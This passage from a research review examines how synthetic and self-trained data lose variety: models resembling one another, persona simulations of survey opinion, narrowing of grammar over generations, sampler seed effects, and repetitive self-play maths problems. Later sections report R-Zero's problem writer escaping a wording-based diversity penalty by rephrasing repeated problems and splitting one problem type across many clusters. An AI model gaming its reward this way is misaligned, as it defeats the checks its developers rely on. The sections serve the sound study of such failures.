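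A developer who gathers training data from several models may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the number of models. Jiang and colleagues don't know why the models resemble each other, but they suggest shared data sources or synthetic text in the training data as possible reasons. If synthetic text is part of the explanation, some of this uniformity already comes from models learning from one another's output.

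The study also tested reward models and language-model judges, which select data in many loops. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings and preferences, with 25 people assessing each item. The models matched human judgments less well when answers were of similar overall quality but appealed to different tastes. Those are the cases where a pipeline would need to keep more than one kind of answer.

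### One river, many small streams

In the study's best-known example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, their 1,250 answers appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and added eleven topics. They found that the two-cluster picture was misleading. In the new data, a two-dimensional plot captured only 25–41% of the variation in the embeddings, and none of three clustering methods yielded two clusters for any topic.

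They also had a language model read each answer about time and record what the answer compared time to. They did the same for answers from 43 of the original study's models.

| Answers | River | Second most common | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 from newer models | 80.5% | sculptor, 18.4% | 13.6% |
| 2,150 from the original study's models | 90.2% | thief, 4.5% | 3.3% |

(The shares in a row can add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.)

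The correction is hardly reassuring. Among the newer models' answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, slightly below the 2 that two clusters of equal size would give. Counting every metaphor in every answer raises the number to 6.23, but many of the rare ones came from answers that listed several options for the user. Of the 37 metaphors found, 26 never appeared in an answer that gave only one.

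The topic of time was also a favourable example for the original argument, because it was the least varied of the twelve topics by the original study's measure of similarity within a model.

### A fairer baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is that answers to unrelated requests set too low a baseline for judging whether similarity is high. Any two writers who answer the same request will share a subject, some vocabulary and usually a format, so their answers will easily exceed the 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated requests, even if their ideas differ. Comparison with that baseline can therefore make a score of 0.8 look more extreme than it is.

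A better comparison uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The researchers identified such pairs in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the ideas. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, so a high score doesn't prove that two answers share an idea.

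Even so, same-request pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 in similarity about two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. The newer models repeated themselves about as much as the old ones, with an average within-model similarity of 0.805. The original similarity scores are accurate, but they overstate how often models repeat the same idea.

The evidence on resemblance between models is harder to interpret. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models and found that they came from about eight models. The number would be close to one if each model had its own distinct answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Nobody has worked out what the number would be for 25 independent and varied writers.

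Neither group measured how varied people's answers to these requests would be. The river of time is an ancient metaphor, often traced to Heraclitus, and people might choose it as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but did not use the answers as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The two studies are good evidence that models repeat themselves a great deal on open-ended requests and that one answer can dominate across many models. It is still unclear whether models' range is narrower than people's. The results also provide little evidence about values, since a model could write about rivers every time and still take varied positions on a car ban.

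### Prompts that raise the score

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models, because an alternative sampling method had not helped much. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of one sampling method does not show that other remedies would fail, and that this method had never been shown to increase variety. They tested five rewordings of the prompt, all chosen in advance. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

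The poet prompt made the answers' embeddings much more varied. Their effective rank, a close relative of the Vendi score that estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in, rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average for a single model and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all models pooled. Longer answers can't explain this, because the prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

The number of ideas changed much less. When a language model labelled the main idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas was 3.34 with the plain prompt and 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Among answers that the labeller could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, which makes both results uncertain.

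A developer who generated training data with the poet prompt and checked only the embeddings would see variety nearly triple across the pool, though the evidence for an increase in distinct ideas is far weaker. Prompting can make responses cluster less around a dominant answer, but an embedding score poorly measures how much the range of ideas has grown.

### Facts and writing style

For factual topics, model-written text can be compared with web search results. In 2025, Dustin Wright and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen tested 27 models on 155 topics linked to 12 countries, using 200 ways of asking taken from real chats. They split the answers into separate claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Nearly every model produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. Some of the web's additional claims are presumably wrong, so leaving them out is not always a loss.

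Larger models tended to make less varied claims, but newer models tended to make more varied claims than older ones. Letting a model retrieve documents before answering also increased variety, more for some countries than others. Progress therefore doesn't inevitably make text more uniform, and how varied the text is before a loop begins depends on the model and on what it can look up.

Models can also make other people's writing more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science papers from before the release of ChatGPT. They then compared how much the complexity of the language varied among the originals and among the rewrites. Rewriting cut the variance by 21–50% across all their datasets and models, so the typical distance from the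 average shrank by about 11–29%.

The rewrites seemed to keep the content of the originals, since 87% of the similarity scores between the two were above 0.95. But embedding models can also give a headline and its negation scores that high, so these figures are better evidence that the rewrites kept the subject than that they kept every opinion.

The loss of variety was also uneven. Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting amplified patterns linked to dominant characteristics of writers and suppressed others. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found a related effect in research abstracts, where a model's rewriting weakened traces of the writer's native language. The paper treats this result as an upper bound, since researchers don't all run whole abstracts through the same model.

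Some of the fresh human text that loops rely on to preserve variety has already passed through a model. Sourati and colleagues examined about 778,000 stories, local news articles and computer-science preprints, most of them from 2018 to 2024. Variance in complexity declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. For stories and preprints, the share of text that a detector attributed to AI helped to predict later changes in variance. It did not for local news, and preprints had already been growing more alike before ChatGPT. These results are consistent with AI making writing more uniform, but they don't establish that AI caused the decline.

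### Synthetic people

Developers often try to add variety by telling a model to write in the voices of many different people. In 2024, Tao Ge and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab released Persona Hub, a method and collection built around a billion short descriptions of people, which a model had derived from web text. A developer adds one description to each prompt, and a prompt describing a nurse will usually produce different exercises or requests from one describing a lorry driver. Ge and colleagues removed near-duplicate descriptions by comparing both words and embeddings, but those checks cover only the descriptions, and a model given different descriptions can still produce the same opinion over and over.

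Personas can even help a repeated opinion get past a wording filter. Consider three invented texts:

- "As a night-shift nurse in Leeds, I support the car ban."
- "As a retired farmer outside Omaha, I support the car ban."
- "As a night-shift nurse in Leeds, I oppose the car ban."

Self-Instruct's filter admits a new text only if its ROUGE-L score against every text already in the pool is below 0.7. When the pool contains the nurse's first statement, the farmer's statement scores 0.64, so the filter admits it even though it expresses the same opinion word for word. The nurse's opposing statement scores 0.91, so the filter rejects it.

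Survey research provides the best evidence on what such personas believe, because researchers can compare them with real respondents. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports a Pew Research Center test of "digital twins", models prompted to answer as particular people based on profiles. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

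Ratto compared model personas with ten surveys covering seven subjects, from health to crime. The models were less accurate for people with less education or income, people out of work, and racial and ethnic minorities. They rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in experience, such as access to services, while on others they exaggerated differences by education, sex or race.

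### Why a thousand personas can hold few views

If a model gives every persona the most common answer in that persona's group, it could both exaggerate differences between groups and produce near-unanimity, even though these seem like opposite errors. The table shows how this works for two invented questions put to equal numbers of nurses and farmers.

| Share in favour | Real nurses | Real farmers | Simulated nurses | Simulated farmers |
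|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banning cars from city centres | 60% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| More money for railways | 70% | 55% | 100% | 100% |

On the car ban, the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100. The overall split stays even, so stance entropy remains at 1 bit and the loss of variety shows up only within each group. On railways, the gap disappears and everyone agrees, so entropy falls from 0.95 bits to zero. Real models are less rigid, and the surveys don't show that this is the cause, but it would explain why the direction of the error depends on the question.

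As with answers pooled from several models, the entropy of all the personas' answers is the average entropy within each persona plus the JSD between them. If the model always gives a persona the same stance, the first term is zero, and all the variety comes from differences between personas that the model connects with the question. For example, if the model uses the names, jobs, towns and hobbies of a thousand personas only to infer whether each is progressive or conservative, and assigns each side one position, their answers will contain only two views.

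More detailed profiles don't necessarily solve the problem. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions. Twins built from those answers predicted held-out answers with 72% accuracy, or 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. In the newer tests, however, the detailed twins were no more accurate than personas based only on demographic facts, although their answers correlated better with those of the people they represented.

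Adding more personas wouldn't solve it either. Surveying ten times as many randomly chosen people would cut the sampling error by about two thirds, but simulating more people can't correct the model's errors about them. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes synthetic samples as predictions of public opinion, not measurements, and only as accurate as the model behind them. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it acknowledges that its best simulation recovered the overall partisan split on a few prominent political questions.

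The model may also skew the personas' views if it writes the personas itself. Ang Li and colleagues found in 2025 that simulated American opinion moved further left as models supplied more of each persona's details. In a training pipeline, more detailed biographies could therefore make the personas look more varied while moving their opinions in one direction.

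## What happens to language over generations of self-training?

When a model trains on its own text, wording, grammar and meaning can narrow at different speeds. Guo and colleagues were the first to track all three together, in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They used OPT-350m, a small open model, for three tasks: summarising news articles, completing the abstracts of computational linguistics papers, and writing stories from short prompts. For each task, they trained the first model on human-written examples. They trained each of the next five from a fresh copy of OPT-350m, using only text the previous model had written.

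They measured wording with distinct-3 and meaning with the average distance between sentence embeddings. For grammar, they turned each sentence into a tree of links between its words and averaged the distance between pairs of trees. Each cell below gives the scores, out of 100, for human text, the first model and the sixth.

| Task | Wording | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1, 68.5, 49.2 | 3.2, 1.7, 0.8 | 46.6, 47.2, 46.6 |
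| Abstracts | 75.0, 48.3, 29.5 | 4.5, 3.8, 4.1 | 40.4, 39.4, 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6, 44.2, 38.6 | 4.8, 4.2, 2.0 | 43.7, 41.4, 42.5 |

Wording became less varied in every task, while the meaning scores barely changed. Guo and colleagues conclude that training on generated text affects form more than content. They also report that stories, the most open-ended task, lost variety fastest. The grammar scores fit that claim, but the distinct-3 scores don't. Between the first and sixth models, distinct-3 fell by 13% for stories, 28% for news and 39% for abstracts. Most of the loss of variety in the stories' wording had already happened in the first model, which had trained only on human stories.

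The steady scores for variety in meaning are weak evidence that ideas stayed varied. The researchers compared sentences drawn at random from answers to thousands of different prompts, so differences in subject kept the scores high. The scores would hardly change if the model began to give every story the same moral. Incoherence can also keep the scores high, and the researchers found that sentences within a text fitted together less well over time.

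They tried two changes to the story loop. Discarding the 20% of generated stories that a classifier rated least grammatical sped up the decline, probably because such classifiers give higher scores to common phrasing. Adding unseen human stories to each round, so that they made up about a fifth of the mix, helped only slightly.

### More connectives, fewer questions

Averages over whole texts can hide changes in particular constructions. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, Liu (2026) therefore counted 17 features separately in text from five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts and then trained further on them, with no human text. Liu followed each model for eleven generations, including the original.

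Before measuring anything, Liu assigned each feature a structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations it requires. "However" has depth 0 because a writer can add it to almost any sentence, while a passive such as "the road was closed" has depth 2. The table shows some of the changes in GPT-2, the smallest model.

| Depth | Features that rose | Features that fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | connectives such as "however" (+126%), hedges such as "perhaps" (+44%), dashes (+29%) | exclamation marks (−99%) |
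| 1 | regular past tenses (+80%) | semicolons (−64%) |
| 2 | adverbial clauses (+2%) | question marks (−92%), brackets (−57%), passives (−56%), relative clauses (−28%) |
| 3 | none | subjunctives (−53%) |

Meanwhile, the usual measures of complexity went up. The type-token ratio rose by 10%, from 89 to 98 different words per 100-word stretch. Words became longer, and the trees of grammatical links between them grew 45% deeper. Liu calls this the superficial complexity paradox, because the text looked richer while many constructions were disappearing.

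A score of 98 is a warning sign, since ordinary English keeps reusing words such as "the" and "of". Liu's sampler penalized repeated words, so each model learned from text that already avoided repetition, and the sampler then applied the same penalty to that model's output. This may explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it, because Srivastava also saw "the" become rarer in GPT-2 with an unmodified sampler.

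The "structural" loss in GPT-2 was a loss of particular constructions, and the model did not go back to simple sentences. Embedded clauses per sentence rose by 33%, even though relative clauses became rarer per word. The sentences had grown longer, often by chaining one clause after another.

### Does depth explain the losses?

Liu's structural-depth hypothesis is that features needing more nested relations fade faster. As a rough summary rather than a fitted model, Liu writes

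rate of change ≈ (−α × depth + β × s) × current frequency

Here s measures, from 0 to 1, how much a feature depends on random sampling, and α and β are constants for each model. "However" has a high s because GPT-2 rarely writes the word when it always picks the likeliest next word. The first term makes deep features decline. The second lets surface habits grow, because each model learns from text in which they are already common.

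Across all five models, the speed of a feature's decline had a rank correlation of 0.54 with its depth and 0.23 with its initial frequency. This challenges the standard account of model collapse, in which rare forms disappear first. Still, depth accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the rankings.

The proposed mechanism is less convincing than the correlation. Liu argues that a model must make several correct choices in a row to produce a deep structure, so such structures are easy to lose. But GPT-2 wrote 13.2 passives per thousand tokens when it always picked the most likely word, compared with 5.6 when it sampled at random. If passives depended on a series of unlikely choices, they should have been rarer under the first method.

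As a control, Liu trained GPT-2 on 3,000 fresh human texts per round instead of its own output. The correlation with depth was 0.04, compared with 0.37 under self-training, but the 0.37 could have arisen by chance (p = 0.14). Three more GPT-2 runs, which stopped at the sixth generation, gave only 0.09 to 0.18. The sizes of the changes are better evidence. With human text, no feature changed by more than about 5% per generation, whereas question marks fell by about 22% per generation under self-training.

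The other four models had correlations between 0.50 and 0.71, each significant on its own. Deep features survived in some of them, however. In the largest, Pythia-2.8B, surface features more than quadrupled on average, while depth-2 features fell by only 3% and use of the subjunctive rose by 4%. Pythia-1.4B used 44% more question marks. Across the models, surface features grew relative to deep ones.

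Every prompt was the opening of a statement, and the texts drifted towards essays, which contain few questions or exclamations. Leaving out question marks and exclamation marks raised the pooled correlation slightly, to 0.57, so those marks did not cause the correlation. All five models are small by current standards, and real pipelines usually include some human text.

More hedging and fewer questions could change how firmly a text states a position. Liu did not label the positions in the texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether opinions changed too.

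### A text-entropy filter inside the loop

A filter can also look for repetition within a single document. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tested one that needs no language model. At each position in a document, it finds the shortest run of words that has not appeared earlier, and records the length of that run, Λ. For a document of n words,

entropy rate = n log₂ n / (sum of all Λ)

Repetition makes the runs longer and lowers the score. In the invented sentence "Cars harm cities and cars harm children", the lengths are 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10. The score is 7 × 2.81 / 10 = 1.97 bits per word, compared with 2.81 for seven different words. Replacing "harm" with "help" both times reverses the opinion but doesn't change the score.

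Mitchell used the score in a six-generation loop with Llama 3.1 8B. In each generation, the model wrote 80 long documents on 40 fixed topics and then trained further on half of them. One series used a random half, and another used the half with the highest entropy rates in each of four genres. At the end, documents from the filtered series had 42% more unique three-word sequences, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less internal repetition than those from the unfiltered series.

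The difference was easy to see in some documents. In an unfiltered essay about kindness from strangers, two nearly identical paragraphs alternated until the model reached its length limit. A filter aimed directly at repeated four-word sequences gave no benefit, and one based on gzip compression gave a smaller benefit.

These gains were all within individual documents, each of which repeated itself less. Overlap in wording between documents was slightly higher with the filter than without it (a Self-BLEU of 0.086 compared with 0.075). A developer who measured only repetition within documents would miss this increase.

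Mitchell describes the gains as lexical. MAUVE, an embedding-based score of how closely two collections of text resemble each other, was nearly the same in every series, at 0.987 to 0.993. But it covered only the first 512 tokens of each document, before much of the repetition began, and it does not measure variety of ideas. Mitchell did not measure stance, so the experiment shows that a filter can keep wording varied in a self-training loop, but not whether the range of views narrowed.

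The 80 final documents in each series came from a single trained model, so the very low p-values don't measure how much another run would differ. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did show the same trend. The filter did not protect general ability, since accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 73% to about 65% in every series.

### Silent collapse

Developers often judge a language model by its perplexity on held-out human text. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, describes a stage of self-training in which such validation scores hold steady or improve while the model's internal variety shrinks. Zhang measures that variety mainly by predictive entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, averaged over a fixed set of prompts.

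In one run, GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own text, starting from Wikipedia articles:

| Generation | Predictive entropy | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 |

By the third generation, entropy had fallen by 39%, while perplexity was still better than at the start. In each of five runs with a small model trained on children's stories, the internal decline came before visible collapse, typically by two generations.

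Zhang's definition of visible collapse makes this warning period look longer, because it requires perplexity to exceed five times its best earlier value. GPT-2 crossed that threshold, a perplexity of 115, in the seventh generation. But its perplexity had already doubled by the fourth, and any developer checking it would have noticed by then.

Falling entropy doesn't prove damage either. In another GPT-2 run, Zhang reduced the share of generated text whenever entropy fell. Entropy still dropped from 3.48 to 2.46 over ten generations, but perplexity improved from 30.9 to 21.0. A model's next-word predictions can become more concentrated simply because it has learned the genre.

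Zhang's repair tests are better evidence that the hidden changes matter. In one of the children's-story runs, Zhang briefly retrained saved models from several generations, each on a mixture containing 0.5% human text. Perplexity after this repair was 64 for the second generation and 57 for the fourth, but 124 for the eighth. Longer training with 10% human text brought every model's perplexity back to between 37 and 41.

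In silent collapse, a model's output loses variety but its validation scores do not reveal the loss. This does not show that a measure of wording would also miss it. Predictive entropy cannot distinguish less varied opinions from less varied phrasing.

### When the sampler speeds up the loss

Some of the rapid losses reported for self-training may come from a software setting. Programs that generate text use random numbers to choose among likely words. Researchers often fix the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, so they can repeat a run. In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, one fixed seed for a batch gives every prompt the same random numbers at each step. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied the effect of reusing that seed in every generation of self-training.

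At each step, vLLM draws a random number x for every word in the vocabulary, and picks the word with the highest ratio of probability to x. A word with a very small x therefore wins in many unrelated texts. If its probability is p, it wins on average in a share of texts equal to

e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

A word with a probability of 5% and a draw of 0.01 appears at that position in about 83% of the texts. Training on these texts raises the word's probability, and the same draw favors it again in the next generation. If its probability rises to 10%, it appears in 91% of the texts.

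Liu and Han separated the effects of sharing a seed across prompts and reusing it across generations. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were still unique after three generations of training StableLM-2-1.6B on its own text. All four runs started at 0.98 or higher.

| | Seeds reused in each generation | New seeds in each generation |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all prompts | 0.15 | 0.96 |
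| A separate seed for each prompt | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Only the combination caused the rapid loss, and one phrase eventually appeared in every text. When Liu and Han gave the final model a separate seed for each prompt, the unique share recovered to 0.82, but the phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts.

Liu and Han found signs of the same problem in data that Kazdan and colleagues released from a 2025 experiment with the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. In one round, three quarters of the rows were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han do not know how much this affected the experiment's conclusions. The effect also depends on the sampler and did not appear at a temperature of 0.7.

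With separate seeds, the wording measure missed a different failure. Five of the eight models tested drifted slowly, but three became incoherent within three generations while nearly all their four-word sequences stayed unique. By the third generation, 93% of the texts from IBM's Granite-3.3-2B contained a long run of symbols. Two Qwen models drifted into word lists and switched between languages. Gibberish rarely repeats itself, so it scores well on this kind of measure, but perplexity did reveal the change.

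### Drawing on several models

Developers can also generate training text with several models instead of one. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers to about 13,500 questions. In the single-source version, one Llama model wrote all the answers. In the multi-source version, Llama and three models from other developers each wrote a quarter. A third version used human answers. The study ran only one round of training, so it shows the effect of several sources at the start of a loop but not over generations.

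The clearest benefit was in predicting human text. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on its own answers raised its perplexity on human answers from 8.3 to 11.0. Training it on answers from four sources instead lowered perplexity to 6.9, and training it on human answers lowered it to 4.3.

The effect on wording was smaller. The 8-billion-parameter model's lexical diversity within individual answers was 75.1 out of 100 before training, 73.1 after training on one source and 75.5 after training on four. Its diversity between answers was no higher with four sources (53.0 compared with 53.7). The 70-billion-parameter model's answers did differ more from one another with four sources, by 1 to 4.5 points depending on the size of the models that wrote the data.

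Semantic diversity did not differ significantly between the versions. But Schaffelder and Gatt adapted their measure from Guo and colleagues, and it also compares random sentences from answers to different questions. All the scores were around 0.95 out of 1, which left little room for a difference. Using several models helped keep wording varied in some settings, but there is no evidence on whether it kept views varied. Jiang and colleagues found that models resemble one another, which may also limit what extra sources add.

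### When wording misleads and when it warns

The sampler may explain much of the disagreement between these results. Liu repeated the loop for five generations with other sampler settings. At a temperature of 0.7 with a tighter limit on unlikely words, nearly all features declined, including the connectives and hedges that had risen before. With unrestricted sampling at temperature 1, features at depth 2 fell by 26.5% and shallower ones by about 11%. The growth of surface features therefore depended on the original sampler, which combined moderate randomness with a penalty for repetition.

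Guo and colleagues sampled at temperatures from 0.3 to 0.7, and their scores for varied wording fell in every task. Grammar also narrowed in stories and news summaries, so a developer measuring only wording would have had a warning. News was the only task in which the scores for wording, grammar and meaning all fell between the first and sixth models, and its meaning score fell by just 1%. For abstracts, wording and meaning narrowed while grammar became slightly more varied. Reusing a shared seed also produced an obvious loss of variety in wording and a sharp rise in perplexity.

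The strongest cases of a misleading surface measure are GPT-2's rising type-token ratio and the incoherent models whose word sequences stayed unique. In both experiments the sampler penalised repeated words, which also encourages new wording. Neither experiment ran the same loop without that penalty, so its effect is unknown. Mitchell did compare loops with and without a filter, and found a milder mismatch between variety within documents and variety across them.

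Kovač and colleagues tracked political lean, but none of these six experiments labelled the positions taken in the texts. The experiments show that word counts can miss the loss of questions and even of coherence, so it is plausible that they would also miss a loss of opinions.

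## Do penalties on repeated wording keep self-written practice problems varied?

Researchers studying the self-play system R-Zero have tracked both its penalty for repeated wording and how often the underlying mathematics repeats. Their work is the most direct test of whether problems can score as varied under a rule about wording while their content repeats.

### How R-Zero trains

R-Zero's Challenger and Solver take turns training. In each round, the Challenger first trains for five steps on its difficulty reward minus the BLEU-based penalty. It then writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver trains for 15 steps on those where its own answers partly agree, using its most common answer to each problem as the answer key.

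At first this works well. Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, and its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from about 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds. Without the wording penalty, the average reached only 45.8.

The gains don't last. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. Huang and colleagues suggested that a loss of diversity might also contribute to the decline, because errors in the answer key don't seem to fully explain it. The share of correct answers in the larger model's key fell from 71% in the first round to 42% in the fourth, but that model was still improving at 49%, while the smaller model began to decline when 71% of its key was still correct.

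### A falling penalty and rising repetition

Li and colleagues, who developed R-Diverse, found evidence that R-Zero's practice problems became less varied during training. Problems increasingly repeated how earlier ones were solved, both within rounds and between them. R-Zero's penalty for repeated wording fell over the same period, which indicated that variety was increasing.

They also had GPT-4o compare each new problem with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Meanwhile, R-Zero's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 in round three to 42.9 in round five, close to its starting score.

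The 84% is hard to interpret by itself. The judge is instructed to count two problems as duplicates if they need the same core method, such as the quadratic formula, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt, so even a good textbook might have a high share of duplicates. The store of earlier problems also grows every round, which makes a match more likely even if the Challenger doesn't change. But with the same judge, the share of duplicates in R-Diverse fell from 59% to 53%, so the growing store probably doesn't explain the whole rise in R-Zero.

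### Two ways to escape the penalty

Li and colleagues blame two features of the penalty: it compares problems only within a batch, and it compares only their words.

One of the researchers' examples is a problem about counting the ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. The Challenger wrote it three times in different rounds, with slightly different openings. The researchers present this as a case that word comparison misses, but the BLEU scores between the versions are about 0.48 to 0.63, high enough that R-Zero would have put all three in one cluster if they had appeared in the same batch. It missed the repetition because they came from different rounds.

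Another example is a better illustration of new wording hiding an old task. In one problem, 10 houses in a row each get one of three colours. In the other, a mayor chooses from 10 colours for 20 numbered houses. Neighbouring houses must differ in both. The two texts share few word sequences, but the same formula solves them. With n houses and k colours, the first house can have any colour and each later one any colour except its neighbour's:

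number of ways = k × (k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹

For the first problem this gives 3 × 2⁹, or 1,536.

### Comparing solutions instead of words

R-Diverse addresses both weaknesses. It stores problems from earlier rounds, and the Challenger loses reward if a new problem is too similar to the closest stored one or to the store as a whole. The Solver also practises on old problems, which make up 30% of its training data.

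To compare problems, R-Diverse has a code-writing model translate each one into a short Python function that would solve it. The function replaces the story with variables such as x and y and treats the numbers as inputs. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs becomes:

x + y = 35
2x + 4y = 94

A puzzle about motorcycles and cars would produce the same equations with different numbers. Another model then computes an embedding of each problem's code, and R-Diverse measures how similar the embeddings are. R-Diverse uses the code only for comparison, so the code can be useful even if it contains a mistake.

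With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.6. Li and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.6 |
| No memory of earlier rounds | 49.6 |
| Memory, but no penalty for resembling old problems | 49.9 |
| Memory, but no practice on old problems | 51.2 |
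| No comparison of solutions | 50.5 |
| Comparison of solutions without translating into code | 50.8 |
| Comparison of code without embeddings | 51.1 |

Removing the memory lowered scores by 3.0 points, more than the 2.1 lost by removing the comparison of solutions. Much of R-Zero's weakness may therefore have come from checking only one batch at a time, which a developer could fix while still comparing only words. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller gaps may mean little.

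Comparing solutions need not be slow, either. Li and colleagues found that replacing BLEU with code embeddings slightly reduced computing time.

### Rewarding rarely visited topics

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, took another approach with a system called Prism. Before training, Mishra computed embeddings for about 12,500 existing competition problems and divided them into 128 clusters. Prism assigns each new problem to the nearest cluster and keeps a running count of visits from round to round. The Challenger's reward is

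difficulty score × (1 + 5e⁻ᵛ)

where v is the number of visits to the problem's cluster divided by the average for all clusters. An unvisited cluster multiplies the reward by 6, a cluster with average traffic by 2.8, and one with three times the average by only 1.2. Problems that are too easy or too hard earn nothing, however unusual they are.

| Who wrote the problems | Clusters in use | Share of problems in the ten busiest clusters |
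|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 80% |
| Prism | 107 | 42% |

The model wrote less varied problems after R-Zero's training than before it, despite the penalty on repeated wording. One cluster held 951 problems, almost all about when one polynomial divides another.

The R-Zero row is better evidence than the Prism row. Mishra rewarded Prism, but not R-Zero, for spreading its problems across these same clusters, so Prism's high score on this measure is no surprise.

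Prism's effect on test scores is less clear. It scored 81.0% on MATH-500, compared with 79.6% for R-Zero, but its score fell below R-Zero's when the bonus for rare clusters had a weight of 1 or 8 instead of 5. Mishra describes rerunning R-Zero under matching conditions, yet all seven R-Zero scores are identical to the second decimal place to those Huang and colleagues published, so the comparison may be less closely matched than Mishra describes.

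### Repetition is not the only problem

In October 2026, R-Zero's lead developer, Chengsong Huang, and colleagues re-examined the system in *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang et al., 2026). They had a stronger model sort a sample of 200 training problems from each round by type of exercise. The five most common types made up 17% of the sample in round one and 69% in round five.

They also found that clustering by BLEU had split the most common problem type in round five into 22 clusters. Because the penalty grows with cluster size, splitting a type reduces the penalty for repeating it. Suppose one type fills 44% of a batch. Each of its problems would lose 0.44 from its reward if they were all in one cluster, but only 0.02 if they were split evenly across 22.

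But many of the problems were impossible to answer because they contradicted themselves or left out necessary information. In the house-painting problem, for example, the mayor must give each of 20 houses a "unique" colour from a palette of 10. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five, and only 27.6% of those that passed the agreement filter in round five were valid. The filter apparently increased the share of flawed problems, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove them. This may be because flawed problems often produce the partial agreement that the filter selects for.

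The researchers tested whether this mattered by training one model on 1,273 problems, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with the invalid ones repaired. The model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9 on average, compared with 46.5 for the other.

Their own system, R-Quest, checks both validity and novelty. For novelty, a frozen copy of the base model compares each problem with eight others chosen at random from the batch, and the Challenger gets no difficulty reward if any of them is the same type of exercise. If a share p of the batch is of the same type, the chance of passing is about

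(1 − p)⁸

This is 43% when the type fills a tenth of the batch and 6% when it fills three tenths.

After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 51.9 and R-Zero scored 34.6, compared with 46.2 for the untrained model in this test set-up. Without the novelty check, R-Quest declined mildly but stayed above the untrained model. Without the validity check, it collapsed in the later rounds. Repetition therefore seems to explain only part of R-Zero's decline, and invalid problems probably contributed more to the late collapse.

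*Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that, in self-play experiments, a strict data filter prevented collapse with every reward tested, but no reward prevented it without the filter.

*Questioning the Questions* also casts doubt on the size of R-Diverse's benefit. In a rerun over five rounds, R-Diverse's best score was 0.7 points above R-Zero's, compared with 3.5 in the original paper. The researchers rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description, so implementation differences could explain some of the discrepancy.

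Raising the number of comparisons from eight to sixteen reduced the share of the five most common problem types in round four from 30.0% to 16.8%, but mathematics scores were lower throughout. The stricter check may have discouraged harder versions of familiar exercises, which are useful practice.

### Did the wording measures hide the loss?

An earlier result seems to conflict with the falling penalty. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that the variety of two-word sequences in R-Zero's problems dropped from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, so one simple measure of wording did show a warning sign.

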